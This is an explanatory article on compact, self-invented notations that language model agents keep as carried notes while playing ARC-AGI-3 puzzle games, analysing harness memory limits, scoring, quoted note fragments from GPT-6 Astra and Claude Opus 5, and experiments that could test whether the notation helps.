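# Self-invented symbolic notation as working memory in language model agents

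## What a self-invented notation is and what it is for

A self-invented notation is a shorthand that a language model makes up during a long task and reads back later to continue. Its symbols usually stand for objects, positions, rules and remaining steps. Language model agents write such notations. A language model is a program that produces text in small pieces called tokens. It becomes an agent when it acts in an environment over many steps and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. An episode is one continuous attempt at a task, from the first observation to success, failure or the step limit.

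The clearest published cases date from 2026 and come from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a compact, code-like shorthand as it played, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* quotes several lines of them. These notes may help the model play, but a capable model might play just as well with notes in plain English, and a tidy line of symbols might record a rule that fails on the next level. It is also unclear how much a reader can learn from the notes about what drives the agent's choices.

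Language models wrote working notes well before they acted as agents. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained models to write the intermediate steps of sums and short programs on a "scratchpad" before answering, which made the answers more accurate. The researchers chose the layout of those steps, and each scratchpad was used for a single answer, whereas an agent's notes may have to last for hundreds of actions.

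### How an agent carries information forward

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines an agent as an application that repeatedly calls a language model and executes the actions the model requests. The model keeps nothing between calls, so whatever the agent needs for its next decision has to be in the text of the next prompt. Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026) build their experiments in *State Design Matters* around this fact.

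The software around the model, called the harness, assembles that prompt. On each turn it sends the model an observation and whatever part of the past it has kept. The model then reasons, and in current models much of this is hidden reasoning, text that comes before the visible answer and that outside readers usually cannot see. Next, the model writes its visible reply, which names an action and may contain other text. The harness passes the action to the environment, the environment changes, and the next turn begins with a new observation. If the harness includes the model's own text in later prompts, that text serves as carried notes.

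In symbols, the memory changes like this:

m(t) = f(m(t−1), o(t), a(t))

Here t is the number of the turn, o(t) is the observation on that turn and a(t) is the action that the agent chose. The memory at the end of the turn is m(t), and m(t−1) is the memory it started with. The letter f stands for whatever procedure makes the new memory out of the old one. On the following turn the agent chooses its action from the new observation and this memory:

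a(t+1) ~ π(· | o(t+1), m(t))

The letter π stands for the policy, which is the model's probabilities over the possible actions given its current input. The sign ~ means that the agent draws its action from those probabilities.

Researchers implement f in different ways. Wong and colleagues add the reward to its inputs and make a separate call to the same model, instructing it to summarise the past in at most 25 tokens. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an ARC-AGI-3 agent that likewise acts on the current observation and a stored account of the game. In the simplest arrangement, the model writes its notes in the same reply as its action, so it writes the note for turn t before seeing what a(t) did. If it writes "Door open" in the reply that sends the agent into the door, the note is a prediction, and the result arrives only with o(t+1). If the door stays shut and the agent doesn't correct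 the note, the error enters m(t+1) and everything built on it.

If f leaves something out, the agent can recover it only by observing it again. This hardly matters for some facts, since a door that is still on the screen will be in the next observation. But no later observation will show that a certain tile sent the player back to the start seven turns ago, or which of two identical switches the agent has already tried. Notes are useful mostly for keeping facts like these, along with the agent's world model, which is its account of how the environment works and what an action will do.

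### The setting: ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of machine reasoning, described the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a frame, a 64 by 64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. Nothing moves until the player acts. Each game offers some subset of five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

The designers also kept out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". An agent therefore has to find a name for an object before writing about it. Every game has several levels, and the design rules set a minimum of six. The first level is easy and effectively serves as a tutorial for the basic interaction. Later levels combine what the player learned earlier.

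Scoring depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. For each level ARC Prize takes as its baseline h the action count of the upper-median human, ranked among people who completed the level on their first encounter with the game. An agent that finishes the level in a actions scores

(h / a)²

so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. ARC Prize caps a level's score at 115%. (The formula as printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the accompanying text gives 115%.) A game's score is an average over its levels in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 weight 2 and so on, and unfinished levels pull down the maximum: an agent that completes four levels out of five can get at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The final figure is the mean over all games. On the official leaderboard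 ARC Prize also stops an agent that has used five times the human count on a level, so a level completed within that budget is worth at least 4%.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can reason and write notes without lowering its score. Forgetting lowers the score when the agent has to use actions to relearn something. For example, on a level with a human baseline of 10 actions, an agent that finishes in 10 scores 100%, while one that uses five more to relearn what a key does scores (10/15)², or 44%.

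ARC Prize tests models under two harnesses. Its *Official Testing Policy* describes one of them, the Standard harness, as a minimal interface, the same for every provider, in which the model carries forward the notes it chooses to keep. In the system prompt, the fixed instruction that opens a game, ARC Prize tells the model that its entire reply will carry over to the next turn. The reply can be free text as long as it contains the name of an available action, according to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*. The model gets no tools by default and cannot run code.

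OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also truncated it by dropping the oldest messages. An agent's notes are part of those messages, so a note from turn 3 disappears with turn 3 unless the agent has copied it into a later reply. The oldest messages cover the tutorial level, where the designers put the basic lesson of the game.

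Under the Provider Adapter harness, a model uses the memory features its provider built for it. The harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. Instead of truncating a long record, it uses compaction, in which the model or its provider replaces the record with a shorter version so that work can continue. The same model can score very differently under the two harnesses (62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra).

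Compaction can also lose information. *Context Compaction Theory* points out that after compaction the agent sends the model only the shortened version, so the model no longer has anything the summary omitted. The timing of the summary matters too. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a run on BrowseComp, a test of web research, in which a summary made at a fixed interval interrupted the model's reasoning and omitted four facts it had already verified, so it had to guess.

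The Standard harness is more revealing than the Provider Adapter for studying notations, because the model can carry forward what it worked out earlier only through the visible text. With the Provider Adapter, a model could write poor notes and play well anyway, because its earlier reasoning is still available.

### How little fits in the record

A frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells. If the harness writes each cell as a single character with nothing between them, a record of 175,000 characters holds 42 frames, with just under 3,000 characters left for all replies and notes. Adding a line break after each row increases a frame to 4,160 characters, and 42 frames still fit.

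Separators greatly reduce the number of frames that fit in the record. According to ARC Prize's *Game Schema*, frames arrive as JSON, a common text format for data, with each cell as an integer from 0 to 15. If a harness pasted that format into the prompt unchanged, a comma after each number would bring a frame to at least 8,192 characters, and the record would hold at most 21 frames. With a space after each comma, it would hold at most 14. The numbers from 10 to 15 take two characters each, which reduces the count further. If all 16 colours were equally common, the record would hold 17 whole frames with bare commas. A harness can also convert the grid to a more compact format before the model sees it, so 42 is best read as the upper end for complete frames in plain characters.

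The sixth level of vc33, one of the public games, takes about 50 actions. Even under the most generous assumption, an agent that finishes it in that many can no longer see its first moves by the end, and one that uses its full budget of about 250 actions sees about a sixth of them at any time. Animations reduce that share further, because one action can return several frames. For a smaller open model with a shorter window, ARC Prize publishes a template that sends only the last two steps because, it says, the JSON grids fill the context so quickly.

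*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that an ARC-AGI-3 agent's developers tried the obvious remedy of sending only the cells that changed, then abandoned it. This used far fewer tokens, but in these games stepping on a plate in one corner may change an icon on the far side of the screen. Models that received only the changes kept concluding that their actions did nothing, and they fell into loops. The paper bases this on development runs and gives no measured comparison, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect is. It does show how a compact format can lose the connection between an action and its result that the agent needed to notice.

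### One situation, written twice

The following example is constructed; no model produced it. An agent has picked up a key and has yet to reach a locked door. Columns count from the left and rows from the top, and each move covers one cell. At turn 12 it might write:

> It is turn 12. I am at column 20, row 31, carrying the yellow key I picked up on turn 9. The locked door is at column 44, row 31. A wall at column 30 stands between me and the door, with a gap at row 25. I think the key opens the door, because both are yellow, but I have not tried it. On turn 5 a red tile sent me back to the start, so I will avoid red. Next I go up to row 25, across to column 44 and down to the door.

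Or it might write:

`T12 P=(20,31) K+ D=(44,31) wall x30 gap y25; K→D?; red=reset; U6 R24 D6`

Both versions record the positions, the key, the wall and its gap, the untested guess about the door, the danger of red tiles and the route. The shorthand is also easy to update. After one step upwards, the agent changes `T12` to `T13`, `(20,31)` to `(20,30)` and `U6` to `U5`, and copies the rest. To update the paragraph, it has to rewrite several sentences, and it may phrase the same facts differently each time. Wong and colleagues make the same general argument for symbolic formats, that prose can leave values implicit and describe one state in many ways, while explicit variables are easier to keep consistent.

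The shorthand omits the colour of the key and the door, which was the only reason to think they belong together. If a blue key turns up on the next level, nothing in the line will help the agent choose. The question mark after `K→D` preserves the doubt about the door, but `red=reset` reads like an established rule, although it is based on one event on turn 5. `D` means "door" in one place and "down" in another. A person can tell which is meant from the letter's position, and a model probably can too, but the line has no legend, and after forty turns of copying the record may no longer contain anything that shows what an ambiguous symbol means.

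The paragraph is about 410 characters long and the shorthand about 70, but the shorthand saves little room in the record. With frames written at one character per cell, the record would hold about 39 turns if the agent wrote the paragraph on every turn and 42 if it wrote the shorthand, because the frames take up nearly all the space. If self-invented notations help in ARC-AGI-3, saving space is therefore unlikely to be the main reason. More plausible reasons are that an agent can easily copy a short line on every turn, which keeps its contents available when old messages are dropped, and that explicit variables are easier to update without mistakes.

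### What a good record of the state should do

The state is everything about the present situation that matters for choosing the next action. Wong and colleagues use four criteria for a good state representation, taken from earlier work on how machines learn to act.

The representation should be sufficient for acting (Markovian), so that an agent that has it gains nothing further from the history. A single ARC-AGI-3 frame does not always meet this standard. When ARC Prize maps out a game automatically, it identifies each situation by the frame together with any hidden state. The representation should also let the agent judge how promising its situation is and which actions are likely to lead to success. In the example, `K+` and the route to the door provide this information. The representation should be general, so that it carries over to new situations that would turn out similarly. Here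 `red=reset` might be useful on the next level, but `gap y25` almost certainly won't be. Finally, the representation should be small.

These criteria conflict. Dropping the colours made the line smaller but less general. Wong and colleagues add that nobody can tell from the format alone whether a representation meets the criteria. Even if a notation looks precise to a human reader, the only way to find out is to measure how well an agent does with it, and the answer can differ between tasks and models.

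### Four things that share the name "notation"

It is easy to confuse evidence about one kind of compact format with evidence about another. To tell the formats apart, it helps to ask who chose the symbols, when, and what would expose an error.

In many experiments, the designer devises the format and the model receives the state in it. Wong and colleagues, for instance, write the state of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on three pegs, as `{"A":[2,1,0], "B":[], "C":[]}`. The designer can make sure that every field has one meaning, but has to foresee what will matter. A format with fields only for the player, the key and the door would have no place to record the discovery about red tiles.

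The key-and-door line imitates the central case, a shorthand that the model invents during an episode. The model can add a symbol as soon as it meets something new. But no one has defined the grammar, and the model itself, on a later turn, is the only reader whose interpretation affects the game.

A model can also design a notation beforehand, for use on many tasks. Someone asks it to write down a set of symbols with their meanings, and the same or another model then applies them to problems it has not seen. This case lies between the other two because a model chose the symbols but fixed them in advance, and there is a legend to consult. Success with such a notation shows that models can devise usable formats when asked, but gives little evidence about whether they do so unprompted in the middle of a game.

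Runnable code differs from all of these because running it can expose its errors. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that writes the rules of the game as scripts, forming an executable world model. The agent runs a script against the recorded history of the game, and a mismatch shows that the rule needs revision. An earlier version of the agent kept its memory as prose and lost information when it condensed 2,416 entries into 106. A script encoding the rule that `red` always resets the player would fail if the history contained a red tile that did not, but the line `red=reset` in a shorthand note cannot be tested this way because it does not run. In the Standard harness, where the model cannot run anything, the note stays unchanged until the model reads it beside a frame that contradicts it and notices the conflict.

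## Notations seen in agents' notes during play

In September 2026, ARC Prize published the fullest account so far of a self-invented notation, quoting four fragments of GPT-6 Astra's carried notes. Three fragments come from the game s5i5 and one from wa30 (these are ARC Prize's short codes for its games). ARC Prize explained each fragment in one line, which is enough to read most of the symbols but not all.

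### Reading Astra's four fragments

In the first fragment, from frame 219 of s5i5, Astra describes the current situation:

`L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…`

ARC Prize explains that this line gives the level, a local rotation index and the lengths of mechanisms. So `L8` is level 8, `q2` is the rotation index, and `14=1` means that mechanism 14 has length 1. A reader has to guess the rest. The hub is presumably a piece that other pieces turn around. If q stands for "quarter turn", `q2` means half a turn from wherever Astra began counting. The arrow probably means that part 8 points down, and the dots seem to mark where ARC Prize cut the line short.

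The numbers 8 and 14 are colours. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent gets no list of objects, so Astra had to name the mechanisms itself and used their colour numbers. This works as long as no two mechanisms share a colour. It also means that 8 refers to both a level and a colour in the same short line.

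The second fragment comes from the same frame and is a plan:

`extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`

The number attached to each verb identifies a mechanism, and the number after "to" is its target length. Semicolons separate the steps. The order matters because Astra intends to lengthen mechanism 8 to 3 and later bring it back to 1. A list of only the final lengths, 8=1 and 10=2, would omit the temporary extension, which may be the purpose of the plan, since a longer arm might push something into place or clear a path.

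Astra wrote its targets as absolute lengths ("to 3") rather than changes ("by 2"), which makes the plan easier to resume after an interruption. As an invented example, suppose mechanism 8 starts at length 1, mechanism 10 starts at length 3, and each click changes a length by one. The pair of lengths then goes from (1,3) to (3,3), then to (3,2), and ends at (1,2). No pair repeats along the way, so an agent that has lost its place can look at the lengths and know what to do next. With "by 2", it would have to remember how many clicks it had already made.

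It is less clear why Astra wrote "retract" for mechanism 10 and "shorten" for mechanism 8. The words may be synonyms or refer to different movements. ARC Prize describes all three steps simply as changes to the two mechanisms.

The third fragment, from frame 235, links operations to places on the screen:

`9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)`

ARC Prize explains that the pairs are the coordinates of the controls that perform each operation. So `14+` is the control that lengthens mechanism 14, and an agent operates it by clicking on (59,11). To use the line, a reader must know that the agent plays this game by clicking, and which coordinate comes first. The point (59,11) is towards the upper right of the frame if the column comes first, or the lower left if the row does.

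This control map is probably the most valuable of the four fragments to carry forward, because an agent can read lengths and positions off the next frame but would have to click again to relearn what a control does. The agent can also use the map to act on the other lines. If Astra wanted mechanism 14 at length 3, it would know from `14=1` to add two units and from `14+=(59,11)` where to click twice.

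The last fragment, from frame 708 of wa30, is the closest to English:

`Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`

Here ARC Prize identifies a turn counter, the player's location, what the player is carrying (nothing) and the direction it faces. "West" presumably means towards the left of the screen. The turn counter is at 5, but by frame 708 Astra had taken far more than five turns, even allowing for animations that return several frames per action, so it must have restarted the count, perhaps at the beginning of the level or after a reset.

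Astra may instead have been planning a route, in which case the line gives the expected position after five moves. ARC Prize's explanation fits both readings. The difference matters because an agent that later mistook a forecast for a record would treat the moves as already made.

### Why this is not a programming language

ARC Prize calls Astra's notation "an on-the-fly algebraic shorthand rather than a fully fledged programming language". Unlike a programming language, it has no fixed grammar and no interpreter, which is a program that runs every valid line the same way each time and rejects invalid ones.

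In Astra's control map, `9-=(39,4)` means that the control that shortens mechanism 9 is at (39,4). In Python, `x -= 2` means "subtract 2 from x and store the result in x", so `9-=(39,4)` would produce a syntax error because 9 is a fixed number and cannot store a new value.

The equals sign also changes meaning from line to line. In `14=1` it means "has length", in `rotate=(49,18)` it means "click here to do this", and in `P=(24,20)` it means "is at". An interpreter would need written rules to tell these meanings apart.

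"Shorthand" describes what Astra wrote more accurately than "domain-specific language", a term ARC Prize also uses. A domain-specific language is usually a small formal language for one kind of job. SQL, for example, is used to query databases and has both a grammar and software that runs it.

Astra borrowed nearly all of its signs. Plus, minus and equals come from arithmetic, the bracketed pairs from geometry, the semicolons from programming, the verbs and compass direction from English, and the colour numbers from the game's data. Astra invented the links between these signs and things in the game. It used a colour number to name a mechanism, a minus sign after the number to name a control, and `q` to count rotations. Nobody could look up these meanings, and they would be of little use in a game without hubs or adjustable arms.

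According to ARC Prize's summary, Astra also represented game mechanics as logical rules, but none of the four fragments is clearly such a rule. The control map comes closest because it links an action to its effect, but it has no condition like "if the player touches red, the level restarts". The four fragments are much better evidence that Astra kept track of a situation than that it wrote down general rules, though it may well have written such rules elsewhere in its notes.

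### Claude Opus 5's reflection equations

About six weeks before the report on Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 drew attention for more mathematical notes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model translated tasks into algebraic notation and formulated reflection equations on its own, and that researchers had not seen a model do this before. ARC Prize's results page, *Claude Opus 5* (2026), attributes the model's wins in five public games that no model had previously beaten to "strong logical reasoning", but does not mention a notation.

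The most specific example is an equation in *How Claude Opus 5 Cracked ARC-AGI-3 With Algebraic Reasoning*, a blog post by the software company MindStudio. The post gives the equation only in words, and only approximately, as "four center equals two times axis minus five center". The four and the five are probably colour numbers, as in Astra's notes. If so, the equation gives one object's position as the mirror image of another's.

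The equation follows from what a mirror does. Suppose an object's centre is at column x, its mirror image is at column x', and the mirror line is at column c. The line lies halfway between the two:

(x + x') / 2 = c

Multiplying both sides by 2 and subtracting x gives

x' = 2c − x

With the mirror line at column 31 and the object at column 20, the image is at 62 − 20 = 42. If the object moves three columns left, to 17, the image moves three columns right, to 62 − 17 = 45. The two always move in opposite directions by the same amount.

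An agent can also use the equation to find where the object must be for the image to reach a target. If the target is at column 51, the object has to be at column 62 − 51 = 11, nine columns left of where it started. If each key press moves the object three columns, the agent can calculate before moving it that it needs three presses.

In a game where the player can move the mirror line, the algebra makes it easier to see that moving the line one column moves the image two. With the object still at column 20, moving the line from 31 to 32 moves the image from 42 to 44. The equation also shows why an agent has to locate the line precisely. If the columns run from 0 to 63, the middle of the frame is 31.5, and a mirror there would put the image at 63 − 20 = 43. An agent that rounded the line's position to 31 would always be off by one column.

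MindStudio adds that Opus 5 described a mirrored object in two dimensions as a "reflection about an axis" a few hundred actions later, in a different puzzle. For a vertical mirror line at x = c, this maps (x, y) to (2c − x, y). MindStudio presents this as a generalisation of the first equation, but Opus 5 could equally have worked out the second one from scratch, and two examples aren't enough to tell which.

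### The same kind of rule in plain words

Claude Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, had already found a reflection rule without writing an equation. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, June 2026) reports that the model read its environment "as objects & systems, not pictures". By frame 5 of a game called ar25, it had written "Blue moved LEFT 3, Orange moved RIGHT 3" and concluded that the two were mirror reflections about column 31. It then finished the first level in 24 actions, while Opus 4.7, which never put the rule into words, needed 136.

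Opus 4.8's sentence contains everything needed to write x' = 62 − x. Anyone who knows the mirror is at column 31 can work out where the orange object will be with one extra step of arithmetic. The equation is quicker to use and harder to misread, but it records the same discovery. Noticing the relation between the two objects probably mattered most on that first level, and Opus 4.8 recorded it well enough in ordinary language.

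An agent could recognize objects and systems and still play poorly overall. In another game, dc22, Opus 4.8 announced at frame 30 that it had made a breakthrough: toggles connected the parts of the maze. It cleared the first three levels, but on the fourth it spent about 490 actions going through five theories that contradicted one another and repeating identical clicks. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on ARC Prize's semi-private games, compared with 30.2% for Opus 5.

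The algebra may not have caused that twentyfold difference. Opus 5 also differs from Opus 4.8 in its training and presumably in many abilities, and a model that reasons better about hidden rules may be more likely to write them as equations.

### Whether the behaviour was new

By September, ARC Prize had reported behaviour similar to Astra's in other models, but said that Astra's notes stood out for their precision and density. This may be consistent with the July reports that Opus 5 was doing something new. Opus 5 may be one of the "other models", and the July claim was about translating layouts into algebra, while the September remark covers compact notes more broadly. ARC Prize does not name the other models or quote their notes, so readers cannot check how similar they were.

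A more practical reason to be cautious about calling any notation the first is that, until about June 2026, some models wrote hardly anything that ARC Prize could read. ARC Prize noticed that under its original system prompt, GPT and Gemini models did not "think out loud" in their replies and returned only the name of an action, such as "ACTION1". They may have used symbols in their hidden reasoning, but replays would not have shown them.

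OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* suggests why a model might reply with only "ACTION1". OpenAI trains its models to think in private messages before they reply, and normally keeps those messages in the conversation, so the models have little reason to repeat their thinking in the visible reply. ARC Prize's harness discarded the private messages, so after such a reply the model had only its list of past moves to build on.

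ARC Prize therefore changed the prompt to say outright that the model's text would carry over, which the old version had only hinted at. The change appears in ARC Prize's public code repository as "Update default system prompt". Its purpose was to "explicitly invite carry-forward context alongside the action" and to make clear that the harness would execute the last action mentioned in a reply.

The harness executes the last action a model names, so if a model chooses ACTION1 and then adds that it will use ACTION3 next, the harness will execute ACTION3. A model can still discuss any number of future actions, provided that it names its actual choice last.

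ARC Prize did not retest the six models it had already evaluated, because it estimated the cost at $40,000, so comparisons across the prompt change are unreliable. For example, the absence of notations from GPT-5.5's replies is weak evidence that the model could not have produced them. The problem is smaller for Claude models, since ARC Prize named only GPT and Gemini as staying silent. But Opus 4.7 played under the old prompt and Opus 4.8 apparently under the new one, so the prompt may account for some of the difference between their notes.

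### How spontaneous the notations are

By then, ARC Prize had changed its prompt to invite every model to keep notes, so Astra did not start doing so entirely on its own. The description of that change mentions context and actions but not symbols, equations or brevity, so the compact form appears to have been Astra's choice.

However, the game made some forms of notation more natural than others. ARC-AGI-3 delivers each frame as numbers, and a click requires a pair of coordinates. An agent recording a control's location already has it as `(59,11)` and would have to do extra work to describe it as "the button near the top right". Numbers for objects are also readily available. The same model might write quite different notes about a game it played through pictures or text descriptions of rooms.

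Training may also have contributed. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, so the company could have trained it on similar puzzles. For example, annotators could have labelled good reasoning and useful actions from similar games. Anthropic has not explained the improvement, and there is no evidence that it trained the model on the actual tasks. But if the training examples included reflection equations, Opus 5 would have learned the general technique in training and invented only its application to a particular game.

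Results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, partly support this suspicion. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 there than it did on ARC-AGI-3. On a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before making its first move, which it could hardly have done without prior exposure to the genre. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that this low score might be an isolated case, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games even though it was far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had also made broader gains on Witness, but that they were smaller.

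Kamradt's reply is a fair answer to the charge that Opus 5 learned nothing general, but it doesn't explain where the equations came from. MindStudio mentions reports, without naming their source, that developers had already used prompts and extra software to improve an older Claude model's play on ARC-AGI-3 with a similar strategy. If those reports are correct, people can teach a model to take algebraic notes by instruction, and it would not be surprising if a later model had learned the technique in training.

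### What it would take to test the notation

All of this evidence consists of selected examples. The Astra fragments come from two games, while the public set has 25, and ARC Prize doesn't report how often Astra wrote this way or whether it did so in every game. The three s5i5 fragments also come from a run that had reached level 8. Notes from games where Astra got stuck would help show whether the notation is useful. If those notes were just as compact, the notation is unlikely to explain the successes.

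Researchers could start by counting how many of Astra's notes are prose, shorthand or a mixture, and comparing the results level by level. This is feasible. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and its replays show each action alongside the model's reasoning. Researchers would still have to account for the possibility that hard levels affect both the notes and the score. For example, an agent might write longer, less organised notes because it is stuck.

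A better test would change only the notation. None of the published accounts includes a run in which Astra or Opus 5 had to write its notes in full sentences. Anyone with access to the models could do such a run with ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, which can be used to compare prompt strategies on the same set of games. One group of runs would use the current prompt, and the other would add an instruction to write notes in plain English without symbols or abbreviations.

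Cost is an obstacle, but probably not a prohibitive one. Astra's run at maximum reasoning effort on the semi-private games cost about $26,000 under the Standard harness. If that set still has the 55 games it had in June, that is roughly $475 per game, so one pass through the 25 public games would cost around $12,000. Comparing the two prompts once would cost about $24,000, and the researchers would need several repetitions to distinguish a real difference from luck.

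Even that experiment would answer only part of the question, because Astra could still use symbols in its hidden reasoning and translate the result into English for its notes. If its score stayed the same, shorthand would appear to have no advantage for storing information between turns, but it might still help the model think within a turn. If the score fell, the cause might be the loss of the notation, or following an unfamiliar style instruction might have made a difficult game harder. A third group of runs, with an equally restrictive rule that still allowed symbols, would help distinguish between these two explanations.

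## Written notes compared with retained hidden reasoning

No published run changes only the wording of an agent's notes, but several change what else the agent remembers. These runs roughly indicate how much of the agent's memory is in its notes. If a model plays equally well without its earlier hidden reasoning, its notes probably contain most of what it needs. If it plays much worse, either the notes omit something useful or the model spends too much effort rebuilding what it had already worked out.

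### OpenAI's two settings

In July 2026, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with hidden reasoning retained and compaction switched on. Sol scored 38.3%, compared with 13.3% under ARC Prize's harness, which used neither feature. It also produced about one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

With its reasoning retained, Sol spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies. It completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model had got past the first. OpenAI says compaction improved results further by preserving what Sol had learned over longer runs. But it gives no score for either setting alone, so readers cannot tell how much each contributed to the 25-point gain.

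The experiment compares retained reasoning with the brief notes Sol wrote under the old harness. A model that wrote fuller notes might have lost less.

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize warns that public-set scores are not a valid measure of progress, because developers can tune their systems to those games. This matters little here, since the same model played the same games both times, but it matters more when people compare Sol with other models. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the Opus figure comes from the semi-private games. There is no simple way to convert scores between the two sets. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, yet under its own harness Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

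### The dispute over a common harness

ARC Prize had argued for a common harness since the benchmark's launch in March because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the human intelligence used to build a system for a particular task. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a test that supports this argument. With a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

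Retained reasoning is a different kind of help, because it contains nothing about a game until the model has played it. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted this distinction in his reply to OpenAI. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general API settings available to every user. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considered it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

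The Decoder also asks whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If so, the notes of Claude and GPT models may not be directly comparable, because the models may have relied on their notes to different degrees.

ARC Prize now publishes results under both harnesses. It keeps the Standard harness to compare providers like for like, and because it believes a future AGI (artificial general intelligence) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI is more interested in how its models perform with the settings its customers use. Both are reasonable things to measure, and the second measurement makes it possible to compare one model under two memory arrangements.

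### Astra at six levels of reasoning effort

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before replying. The last column gives the difference between the two scores in percentage points.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
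| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning off under the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort under the Standard harness. She also warns against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

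Reasoning effort changed scores by up to 45 points under the Standard harness and by about 3 under the Provider Adapter. But because the Provider Adapter scores are so close to 100%, the effect might be larger on harder games.

The runs with the most reasoning were the cheapest under both harnesses, probably because the model has to reread the record for every action. A full record under the Standard harness has 175,000 characters, and OpenAI says that its tokenizer turns the grids, which make up most of the text, into about one token per character. A hundred unnecessary actions late in a game could therefore add up to 17.5 million tokens of reading. Longer thinking can easily save more than it costs if the model makes fewer unnecessary moves.

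ARC Prize also compared the 167 pairs of game and effort level that Astra solved under both harnesses. On these, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times faster. The 167 pairs are about a third of the total, assuming ARC Prize ran all 25 public and 55 semi-private games at all six effort levels, which would make 480 pairs.

In these games, Astra's notes were good enough to get it to the end, but it still needed about twice as many tokens without its earlier reasoning. This is fairly good evidence that rebuilding the reasoning takes many extra tokens even when the notes omit nothing essential. But some of the extra tokens may come from extra moves, and ARC Prize doesn't separate those from the tokens spent on rebuilding.

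### Why no reasoning beat a little

Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning off but 17.5% at low reasoning effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain the difference, so any explanation here is conjecture.

With reasoning off, a model has to do any step-by-step thinking in its visible reply, which the Standard harness carries forward. At low effort, it may do a little thinking in hidden text, which the harness discards, and then reply with little more than an action. It would then think more on each turn than with reasoning off, but less of that thinking would be carried forward. From medium effort upwards, it might reason well enough on each turn to make up for the discarded text.

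Chance is another possibility, because ARC Prize uses a single run at each level and doesn't average. A rough calculation makes it unlikely to be the whole explanation. Suppose Astra scored either 0 or 100 on each of 55 games, which is the most variable case, and that results on different games were independent. The standard error of the difference between the two runs would be

√((0.352 × 0.648 + 0.175 × 0.825) / 55) ≈ 0.082

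or about 8 points. The observed difference of 17.7 points is a little more than twice that. A difference this large would be unusual but not extraordinary, especially as this pair of results attracts attention only because it looks strange.

Researchers could test the conjecture by comparing the length of Astra's visible replies at the two settings. The published replays may not be enough for this. According to ARC Prize, the benchmarking harness trims long output and reasoning fields to keep each upload within 16 KB. If the conjecture is right, replies written with reasoning off are the most likely to lose text. The complete replies remain in the tester's local recordings.

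### What could produce the gap

Omitted facts and laborious rebuilding are hard to separate because omitting a fact often means having to rebuild it later. For example, Astra planned to extend mechanism 8, retract mechanism 10 and then shorten mechanism 8 again. A hypothetical reason for this order is that retracting 10 first would block 8. The note records the order but not the reason, which does no harm while the plan works. If a click has an unexpected result, Astra has to work out the reason again, and if the relevant frames have dropped out of the record, it may have to repeat the failed move to discover it.

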